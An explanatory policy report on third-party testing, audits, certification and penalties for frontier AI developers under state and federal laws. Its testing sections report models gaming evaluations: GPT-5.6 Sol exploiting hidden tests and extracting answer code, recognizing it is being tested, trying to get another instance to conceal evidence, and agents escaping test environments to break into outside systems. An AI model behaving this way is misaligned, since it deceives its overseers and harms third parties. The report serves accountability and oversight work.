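# Third-party testing, annual compliance certification and civil penalties as tools for frontier AI accountability

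## What the three tools are and which developers they cover

Third-party testing, annual compliance certification and civil penalties are legal tools for holding the developers of the most powerful AI models accountable. Lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the US Congress have combined them in different ways since 2024. The common idea is that a company should not be the only judge of whether its own models are safe. Outsiders examine the models and the company's conduct, someone signs a statement each year that the company has met its duties, and an attorney general (the chief law officer of a state or of the United States) can sue if it has not.

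As of early December 2026, only part of this is law. California's statute is in force but does not require an audit. Illinois has enacted a yearly audit requirement that starts in 2028. None of the state laws requires a company executive to certify compliance each year, and neither would the main federal bill, which is still pending.

### Why each tool needs the others

Suppose that Ostrander, an invented company, has trained a large general-purpose model. Its written safety rules commit it to withholding any model that could give expert help with a biological weapon until outside testers have tried and failed to get around the safeguards. The testers extract dangerous instructions in 6 of 100 attempts. Ostrander cannot easily dismiss this result, but the result alone does not prevent it from deciding that six is a small number and releasing the model on schedule.

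A compliance audit starts from there and examines what Ostrander did with the test results: who received them, who approved the release, and whether the approval followed the written rules. The auditor need not repeat the tests. Suppose the auditor finds that the release committee met two days before the results arrived. That is a clear breach, but it is hard to say who is responsible. The head of safety assumed that the committee would wait, the committee assumed that the safety team had cleared the model, and the chief executive saw neither document.

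A chief executive who has to sign a yearly certification has a reason to ask for the test results before the auditor does, since a gap would mean she had signed a false statement. Most of the value probably comes from the questions people ask before they sign. But if nobody can act on a false certificate, she may well start signing whatever the legal department gives her.

The other two tools depend on the civil penalty, which is money that a company pays to the state for breaking a law, whether or not anyone was harmed. Damages, by contrast, mainly compensate people for harm they can prove. The penalty also depends on the other two tools. An attorney general who had only the power to sue would have to learn about the early committee meeting from a leak or after a disaster. With test results, an audit report and a signed statement on file, she can compare them.

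Ostrander could still pass every check by writing weak rules. If its rules had not covered biological weapons, the auditor could still have reported full compliance. Some proposals therefore add an adequacy assessment, in which an outsider judges whether the developer's measures reduce risk enough, regardless of what its own rules require.

### Which models and which companies

The definitions determine whether a company has any obligations. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Public Act 104-0538, contains the fullest set of enacted definitions, and much of the federal bill follows its wording closely.

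In Illinois, a **frontier model** is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. One advantage of using operations is that developers can count them in advance, whereas they have to test a model to learn what it can do.

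Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. A **large frontier developer** is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates' revenue counts, the definition includes a small laboratory owned by a rich parent company.

Large developers have the most obligations under the Act. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and not retaliate against whistleblowers. Only large developers must write a safety framework, hire an auditor and register with the state each year. The main penalty section also names only large developers. As worded, a smaller frontier developer that hid an incident would break the Act without facing its main civil penalty, which looks like a gap.

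A **frontier AI framework** is the developer's own set of documented technical and organizational protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. It has to cover ten topics, among them:

- the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, and what the developer does when a model reaches them
- the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
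- the use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations
- the risks of using a model inside the company, including a model that gets round oversight.

The state largely lets developers decide what goes in their frameworks, but a large developer that fails to follow its own framework can face a penalty.

**Catastrophic risk**, the narrowest of the four terms, means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its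 developer or user. The Illinois General Assembly excluded information that is already public in similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination with other software to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property loss.

The definition covers only harm from a "single incident." If autonomous AI agents defrauded 300,000 people of $5,000 each, the loss would be $1.5 billion, but the fraud would meet the definition only if a court treated the whole campaign as one incident.

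Developers must report what the laws call a **critical safety incident**. In Illinois, the theft of model weights or the loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model broke out of a test environment and hacked another company without physically hurting anyone, the incident would count only if it caused the kind of harm that defines a catastrophic risk, or if the model deceived its developer to subvert controls in a way that materially raised such a risk. The federal bill doesn't require death or injury for either theft or loss of control to count.

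That bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. It sorts companies by what they spend as well as what they earn, over the preceding 36 months and with affiliates included:

- A **large** frontier developer has more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending.
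- A **very large** frontier developer has more than $5 billion in gross revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending.

Both conditions must hold, and the test is repeated on the first day of each month. Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit. Very large ones would also need an ongoing adequacy assessment from an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether mitigation is good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This judgment is much more open-ended than checking whether a company followed its own rules.

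The Illinois and federal tests can classify the same developer differently. Suppose Ostrander had revenue of $200 million, $400 million and $700 million over three years, and spent $4 billion on AI. It would be large in Illinois, because last year's revenue passed $500 million, and large under the federal bill, but far from very large. It would need an audit under both and an adequacy assessment under neither. A research laboratory that spent $3 billion of investors' money and earned $30 million a year would be large only under the federal bill. If it earned $10 million a year, it would be large under neither, regardless of how capable its models were.

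In the announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's backers say the spending test spares smaller innovators unnecessary federal red tape. That seems reasonable as far as it goes. The harder problem is that the Commerce Department could raise but not lower the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. The U.S. House of Representatives bill tells the department to consider better algorithms and hardware, which would let developers build dangerous models with less computing power. The computing threshold would then need to come down, and only Congress could lower it.

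### From SB 1047 to the FRONTIER Act

California was the first state to try combining the three tools. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required a safety protocol, a yearly outside audit and a yearly compliance statement signed by a senior officer, and it would have let the state attorney general sue. No state has since come as close to combining all three.

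Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main objection was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialized models might turn out just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill's rules did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that they applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. His point about size also applies to the later laws, which all kept a computing threshold. The implicit reason for keeping it is that new dangerous capabilities tend to appear first in the largest models. This answers part of his objection, but it doesn't address small models that catch up later.

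Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relies mainly on disclosure. It requires developers to publish their frameworks and report incidents, and it bars them from misleading the public about catastrophic risk. An earlier version also required a yearly independent audit from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before Newsom signed the bill in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to SB 53, and it doesn't require an audit either.

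Illinois brought back the independent audit in the Act its governor signed in July 2026. Before the signing, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, had identified the audit as the bill's main difference from the laws in California and New York. In September 2026, attention in California turned to the people and organizations that do the checking, with SB 813 on independent verification organizations and AB 1405 on AI auditors.

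Outside testing has had less success than auditing. In Illinois, a large developer must describe in its framework its approach to using third parties to assess risk, and must summarize with each new model the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Those provisions do not clearly require the developer to allow outside testing, so the table lists them as "disclosure only".

**Laws and bills that regulate frontier developers directly, early December 2026**

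| Instrument | Legal status | Effective date | Outside testing | Annual audit | Signed certification | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | None | Developer's own assessment | Yes | Yes, by a senior officer | State attorney general |
| California SB 53 | In force | 1 January 2026 | Disclosure only | No | No | State attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Enacted, not yet in force | 1 January 2027 | Disclosure only | No | No | State attorney general |
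| Illinois Public Act 104-0538 | Enacted, not yet in force | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Disclosure only | Yes, for large developers | By the lead auditor, not the company | State attorney general; the emergency management agency for registration failures |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Pending in the House | Framework and first audit due one year after enactment, at the earliest | Disclosure only; adequacy assessment for very large developers | Yes, for large developers | By the auditor and the IVO, not the company | US attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in |

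The yearly disclosure statement in Illinois is a registration rather than a certification. It lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, but contains no claim that the company has complied with anything.

### What Congress has done since July

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, that draft already contained transparency duties, incident reporting, independent verification and a three-year clause on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. According to IAPP, states would have licensed the verifiers under the draft. The July bill gives that job to the Commerce Department.

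LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science, Space, and Technology Committee on 23 July. The bill had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Since then, the dispute has been about state laws. As introduced, the bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing or incident reporting. That could end the Illinois audit requirement before anyone has carried out an audit, although the word "new" could be read to exempt existing laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released a section-by-section summary of a revised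 version that would let more protective state laws stand. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The revised version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

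Technology companies have generally wanted a single national standard instead. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. If federal law set only a minimum standard, developers would not necessarily face two full sets of paperwork. Illinois will treat a developer as compliant to the extent that it meets a designated federal standard, provided the standard's requirements for incident reporting and independent audits are at least about as strict as the state's own.

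If the current bill doesn't pass before the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers with a Republican in the White House, and the law firm Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

Other federal proposals use some of the same tools:

- **SAFE AI Act.** Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November. The announcement, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promises outside checks, civil penalties, emergency powers over dangerous models and a floor for state law. A yearly signature is not among the features it lists. Senator Mark Warner has a separate proposal with the same short name, for testing led by the National Institute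 of Standards and Technology.
- **American AI Security Act.** Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced this bill on 10 November. It would give the National Security Agency 30 days, extendable by another 30, to review a model before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Here the outsider is the government, because Gottheimer thinks that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace it.
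- **National AI Charter Act.** Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan comes nearest to joining all three tools. High-risk systems would have to demonstrate safety in government testing facilities, and executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, as described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The plan also covers liability. But it is a framework rather than an introduced bill, it relies on government testing rather than independent testers, and it does not yet define "AI company".

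Wiener, who wrote the vetoed SB 1047, will join the House in January. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, his published agenda includes independently verified safety standards and fines for developers that violate them, but not the signed annual compliance certification that SB 1047 would have required.

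## Testing a frontier model from outside the company

Outside testing comes first in the chain because auditors and attorneys general both need evidence to work from. Only a few organizations do it, including METR, a nonprofit that measures how much models can do on their own; Apollo Research, which looks for models that work against their developers; and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI says outside assessments give it extra protection against self-confirmation, the tendency to find what one hopes to find. But developers control access to their unreleased models, so they can shape a test before anyone runs it.

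### From the risk question to the published result

Ostrander, the invented company whose model produced dangerous instructions in 6 of 100 attempts, would have had to start with a question specific enough to test, such as "Can a persistent user without specialist training get past the safeguards and obtain expert-level instructions?" This defines whom the testers should imitate and what counts as success, while "Is the model dangerous in biology?" is too vague to do either. Ostrander would also have had to write down a threshold before the results came in. Otherwise, with a launch date to keep, it could have decided that six was acceptable after seeing the result.

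OpenAI says in its guide to third-party evaluations that the most useful reports specify both the claim being tested and the result. This may be difficult for the worst risks. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that the severe-risk evaluations in a blueprint for a federal framework rely on methods that do not yet exist.

The next choice is the evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists financial independence from the company and expertise among the requirements, including an understanding of how evaluations go wrong. A firm with good general testing skills but little experience of frontier models might run every task correctly and still miss that the model was cheating.

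Then the two sides agree on access, which largely determines what the evaluator can find out.

| What the evaluator receives | What it can show | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | What an ordinary user can get the product to do | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards |
| A version without safeguards | What the model itself can do | Whether the real safeguards would hold |
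| The model's raw reasoning | Whether it solved a task or exploited a flaw in the test | Anything that the model does not write out |
| Internal records and staff | What happened during training and in-house use, and how the company responded | Records and people that the company does not offer |

When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the final model, a version without the usual guardrails, the model's raw reasoning and written answers to a questionnaire about risk. That is much more than the public could get, but METR still had to take the answers largely on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades outside assessments on four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, assessors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The paper puts the best current practice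 at the first level and treats the top two as not yet feasible.

Evaluators can sometimes test a model without the developer's help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a June 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models as done without company involvement. This is possible for models that anyone can download, but not for an unreleased model on a company's own servers.

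The length of access also matters, because a tester with a week can run a prepared set of tasks but has little time to investigate an odd result. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked developers in a survey for the longest continuous period that an outside evaluator had had with a model before release, with answer options ranging from under one week to over five weeks.

Once testers have access, they try to draw out the model's full ability, a step known as elicitation. Modern models rely on surrounding software, called the "harness", to use software tools and work through long tasks in many steps. OpenAI's guide warns that the harness can change how a system uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. A poor harness makes a capable model look weak, so the report understates the danger even if nobody has lied. OpenAI gave METR a set-up guide for its coding harness,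 presumably to reduce this problem.

Suppose that Ostrander's testers had failed to get past the safeguard in all 100 attempts. A safeguard that fails 3% of the time still has about a 1 in 20 chance of withstanding 100 independent attempts, because 0.97^100 is about 0.05. If a million people later tried the same thing once each, about 30,000 would succeed. A clean result is therefore convincing only if testers make many more attempts than most people would guess, or use a cleverer attack than repetition.

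Tests are better at showing danger than safety. A few successful attacks prove that someone can get past a model's safeguards, but even many failed ones show only that these testers did not get past them with the tools and time they had. A bad result is therefore usually more useful to an attorney general than a good one is to a developer.

Finally, the parties should agree on how the results will be published before anyone knows them. The survey's options range from letting evaluators publish without approval once the model is out, through company review with possible redactions, to the company publishing the report itself after review. A separate option is for the company to commit in advance to including an independently written, unredacted report in the document that accompanies the model. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders rarely see the contracts and often cannot tell whether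 someone softened or withheld a negative finding.

METR's report on Sol is unusually open about the terms of the review. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR says both sides informally understood that this approval covered only confidential information, and that METR changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". A regulator who received only the finished report from a less candid evaluator would have no way of knowing about such restrictions.

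### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11, 71 or 270 hours

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, an estimate of the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the set as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

The measure had worked reasonably well before. In November 2025, METR put an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The range was wide, but every value in it supported the conclusion that the model was a low-risk step up from its predecessor.

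The problem with Sol was cheating, which METR detected at a higher rate than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case Sol used its intermediate submissions to uncover information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

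This matters a great deal to the estimate. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves three and fails three without cheating, and cheats on the other four.

- If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 3 in 10, so the time horizon must be shorter than 16 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, the rate is 7 in 10, so the horizon must be longer.
- If the evaluator throws the four attempts out, the rate is 3 in 6, which puts the horizon at 16 hours but on little more than half the data.

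METR's real figures spread out in the same way:

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the runs that involved cheating also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR did not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement.

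The 11.3-hour estimate, which counts cheating as failure, is a reasonable measure of how well the model does honest software work. It is less convincing as a measure of what the model could do on its own initiative or for someone who doesn't mind how it gets results. A model that finds and exploits weaknesses in its test environment has shown an ability, though not one METR had set out to measure.

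METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared with it. The judgment may well be right, but it depends partly on evidence from the company being examined.

Suppose that a legislature banned the release of any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. Sol would be legal under METR's standard method, although the interval reaches the limit, and illegal under either of the other methods. Lawyers for both sides could cite the same report, and the outcome would depend on a scoring rule that the legislature had probably never discussed. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would not have raised this problem, since even the top of its range was under six hours. A statute can rely on a test result that is far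 from the limit. When the result is close to the limit, or the evaluator doubts the measurement, it would make more sense for the law to require that the scoring rule, the range and the discarded attempts be reported along with the number, and to treat the result as a reason to investigate further.

An accurate finding can also become misleading within days or weeks if the model or its software changes, as Brundage and colleagues point out. They propose that each finding state its assumptions and lapse when they no longer hold.

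### Models that recognize a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would elsewhere. METR saw Sol reason about its evaluation environment and reported "substantial situational awareness", or a good grasp of its own circumstances. METR did not estimate how often this changed the results. In joint work cited in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo and OpenAI found that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behavior. In related work, they found that as reinforcement learning (training by reward) goes on, models can increasingly favor satisfying a grader over doing what the user asked.

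The evidence suggests that some models can detect some tests and that this can change their behavior. It doesn't show that every good result comes from a model changing its behavior for the test. But a law that rewarded good test results would also reward training that made models better at detecting tests, even if no engineer intended that effect.

METR found Sol's overt misbehavior somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected it and shared the incidents, which suggests that OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI shared already included attempts by the model to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence. On this view, a regulator could not assume that a drop in detected misbehavior meant a model was safer. Someone would have to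 find out why it dropped, and METR says that is impossible with traditional pre-release testing because finding the cause requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing only the finished model is not enough. One is evaluation awareness. Another is that some of the worst risks arise while the company is using a model internally, long before release. The third is that much depends on the company's own controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo was seeking work as an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. Its point about timing holds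 anyway, because a test shortly before launch cannot prevent something that happens during training.

### Accidents during testing

The Hugging Face incident was a testing accident. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had reached the open internet from test environments that should have been sealed, and had got into the real systems of outside organizations. METR documented the first case with Redwood Research, another AI safety group, and later investigated the second.

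Outside evaluators have had accidents of their own. OpenAI has described separate incidents in which its models accessed the public internet during cyber evaluations run by Irregular, a security testing company, and by AISI. Irregular had intended its exercises to be isolated. AISI had deliberately left internet access on in its cyber range, a practice network for simulated attacks, so that the agents could find their own tools and work in conditions closer to a real attacker's. It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests, to measure the model's underlying ability.

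AISI's design follows from the advice in the access table. Removing a model's safeguards and making the setting realistic helps an evaluator find out what the model can do, but it also makes an escape more likely and more harmful. Testing in an isolated environment with no internet is safer, but it probably understates what the model can do and may make it easier for the model to recognize the test.

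A legal duty to test dangerous capabilities would need rules on containment and on who pays when an outsider's test damages someone else's computers. If evaluators bore all of that risk, small nonprofits might stop doing the most useful work. Brundage and colleagues recommend a limited legal safe harbor for good-faith auditing and safety research. They would restrict it to those who follow established best practices and ensure that victims still have someone to sue.

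### What state law requires

No state law requires developers to have outsiders test their models. Illinois requires only disclosure about the use of third parties, so a large developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so. But a developer that promises outside tests in its framework has to carry them out, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise as little as possible.

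New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the act does not specify what form an independent assessment should take or who is qualified to do it, and does not require developers to share the output with regulators. A developer could meet the disclosure duty by hiring either rigorous evaluators or a consultant who only works through a checklist.

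The Illinois text does contain several provisions that bear on testing:

- Giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it. A developer can let testers in early without triggering the duty to publish a report.
- Deception by a model does not count as a critical safety incident if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior. Testers can provoke bad conduct without starting the 72-hour reporting clock. Cheating on an ordinary coding test would fall outside this exception, though it would still have to meet the rest of the definition.
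- Large developers must send the state emergency management agency summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This reaches some of the period before release that worries Apollo.
- The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk does not cover a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith.

The rule against misleading statements may matter most for test results. If a developer published the 11.3-hour figure for a model like Sol but left out the other two figures and the evaluator's view that none of the three was robust, an attorney general could argue that the omission was misleading. The developer would reply that it had used the evaluator's standard method. That reply has some merit, and no court has ruled on such a case.

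There are serious arguments against going further and mandating tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says the right mix of assessments depends on how close a model is to a capability threshold, where the company will deploy it and what expertise the developer has in-house. A uniform requirement could waste scarce evaluators' time on models that pose little danger. It could also lock today's methods into law just after the Sol evaluation showed how quickly they can fail. But if developers choose the tests, each company decides how close its own model is to the threshold. The law might avoid most of both problems by requiring developers only to give qualified outsiders access and time, and letting those evaluators choose the tests.

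### The September pledges

Developers have so far made voluntary commitments that go beyond what the law requires. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding independent evaluators with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

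Anthropic moved first, publishing *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* on 18 September 2026. It named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner and acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Tom's Guide notes that the two companies already ran a joint business group and that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against such commercial ties.

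Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, comes closer to the pledge. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. This access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing what they cover.

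Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access. It is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier. Earlier the same week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

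OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, whom it names in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their assignments are narrower:

- **Apollo Research** is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls.
- **Transluce** has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, as it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
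- **METR** will run two assessments, on alignment and on monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- **Goodfire** will analyze models during training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish what it finds.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how much an outside tester's access and freedom to publish depend on the contract. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says that Apollo will receive relevant code, data and training results and can query intermediate versions of models, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, but has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo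 can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence Apollo publishes, so readers might see a worrying conclusion that they can't check. Apollo can also publicly explain its conditions and limits, so readers should at least learn where the gaps are.

Critics say this falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more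 people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program and the choice of partners but concludes that the program does not meet the September pledge. He also notes that OpenAI's announcement cites the White House accord but not Altman's promise.

The limits on conversation matter more because of a dispute in the autumn. OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them said they believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, staff who fear for their jobs will probably tell evaluators less, which makes a right to interview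 them less useful.

A company could make its pledge enforceable by writing it into its safety framework. From January 2028, the Illinois attorney general could then act if the company shut out its evaluators. The company could still change the framework, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

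## Choosing an independent auditor

The Illinois Act requires a yearly audit but lets the developer pick the auditor, negotiate the fee and decide whether to rehire the firm. The auditor's income therefore depends on the company it audits, and it may lose the client if its report is harsh.

Suppose that Ostrander pays its auditor $2 million a year, and the auditor discovers that the release committee met two days before the test results arrived. The auditor must decide whether the early meeting was a material deviation from Ostrander's rules or a scheduling lapse that the company has since corrected. Because the auditor may be able to defend either description, its report could be lenient without anyone offering a bribe or lying. If the auditor has three other clients of the same size, losing Ostrander would cost it a quarter of its income, whereas an accounting firm with 500 such clients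 would lose 0.2%.

Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

Auditors can depend on a developer for more than fees. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in API credits (prepaid use of a company's models) that OpenAI provided free. The model METR used for the analysis came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. An investigator who had to pay for the same computing might have examined much less of the record, so the free credits partly determined how thorough the investigation could be. Neither the credits nor the use of that model shows that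 METR was lenient toward OpenAI.

### Financial ties and competence in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly banned the most obvious conflicts of interest. A developer may not retain an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it may not make the payment, or its amount, depend on the results. An auditing firm that owned shares in Ostrander could not take the job, and Ostrander could not promise a bonus for a clean report. Neither rule covers future contracts, so an auditor who hopes to be rehired still has a financial stake in the result, even if this year's fee is fixed.

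The Act does not define "financial interest". Shares clearly count, but it is less clear whether free computing credits or a joint business like the one between Accenture and Anthropic would. The ban applies to the auditing firm rather than to the individuals on its team. If a team member owned shares in Ostrander, the audit report would have to disclose the conflict, but the Act would not expressly disqualify her.

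The auditor needs experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Because contracting counts, an accounting firm can qualify by bringing in specialists. The audit provisions do not require the auditor to have a license, pass an exam or get state approval. Presumably the developer judges the auditor's competence first, and the attorney general can object afterwards.

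The compliance audit in the FRONTIER Act follows these rules almost word for word, and that auditor would not need a license either.

### California's register and its two kinds of auditor

California has passed rules for AI auditors but does not require any developer to hire one. Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, AB 1405 will make it illegal from January 2029 to offer or conduct a covered AI audit without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit examines the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

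Registered auditors will have to follow three independence rules:

- They may not take an audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity.
- They may not evaluate their own earlier work.
- They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit.

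The rule on interests is broader than the Illinois ban and would plausibly cover a joint business. Under the 12-month rule, if Ostrander's head of safety joined the auditor in March, the auditor would have to keep her off any audit of her old decisions until the following March. But the 12-month rule doesn't cover moves from the auditor to the company it audits, so the lead auditor could apply for a job at Ostrander while finishing the report, unless the rule on interests prohibited it. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, which seems right, since the hope of a future job could easily sway someone more than loyalty to a former employer.

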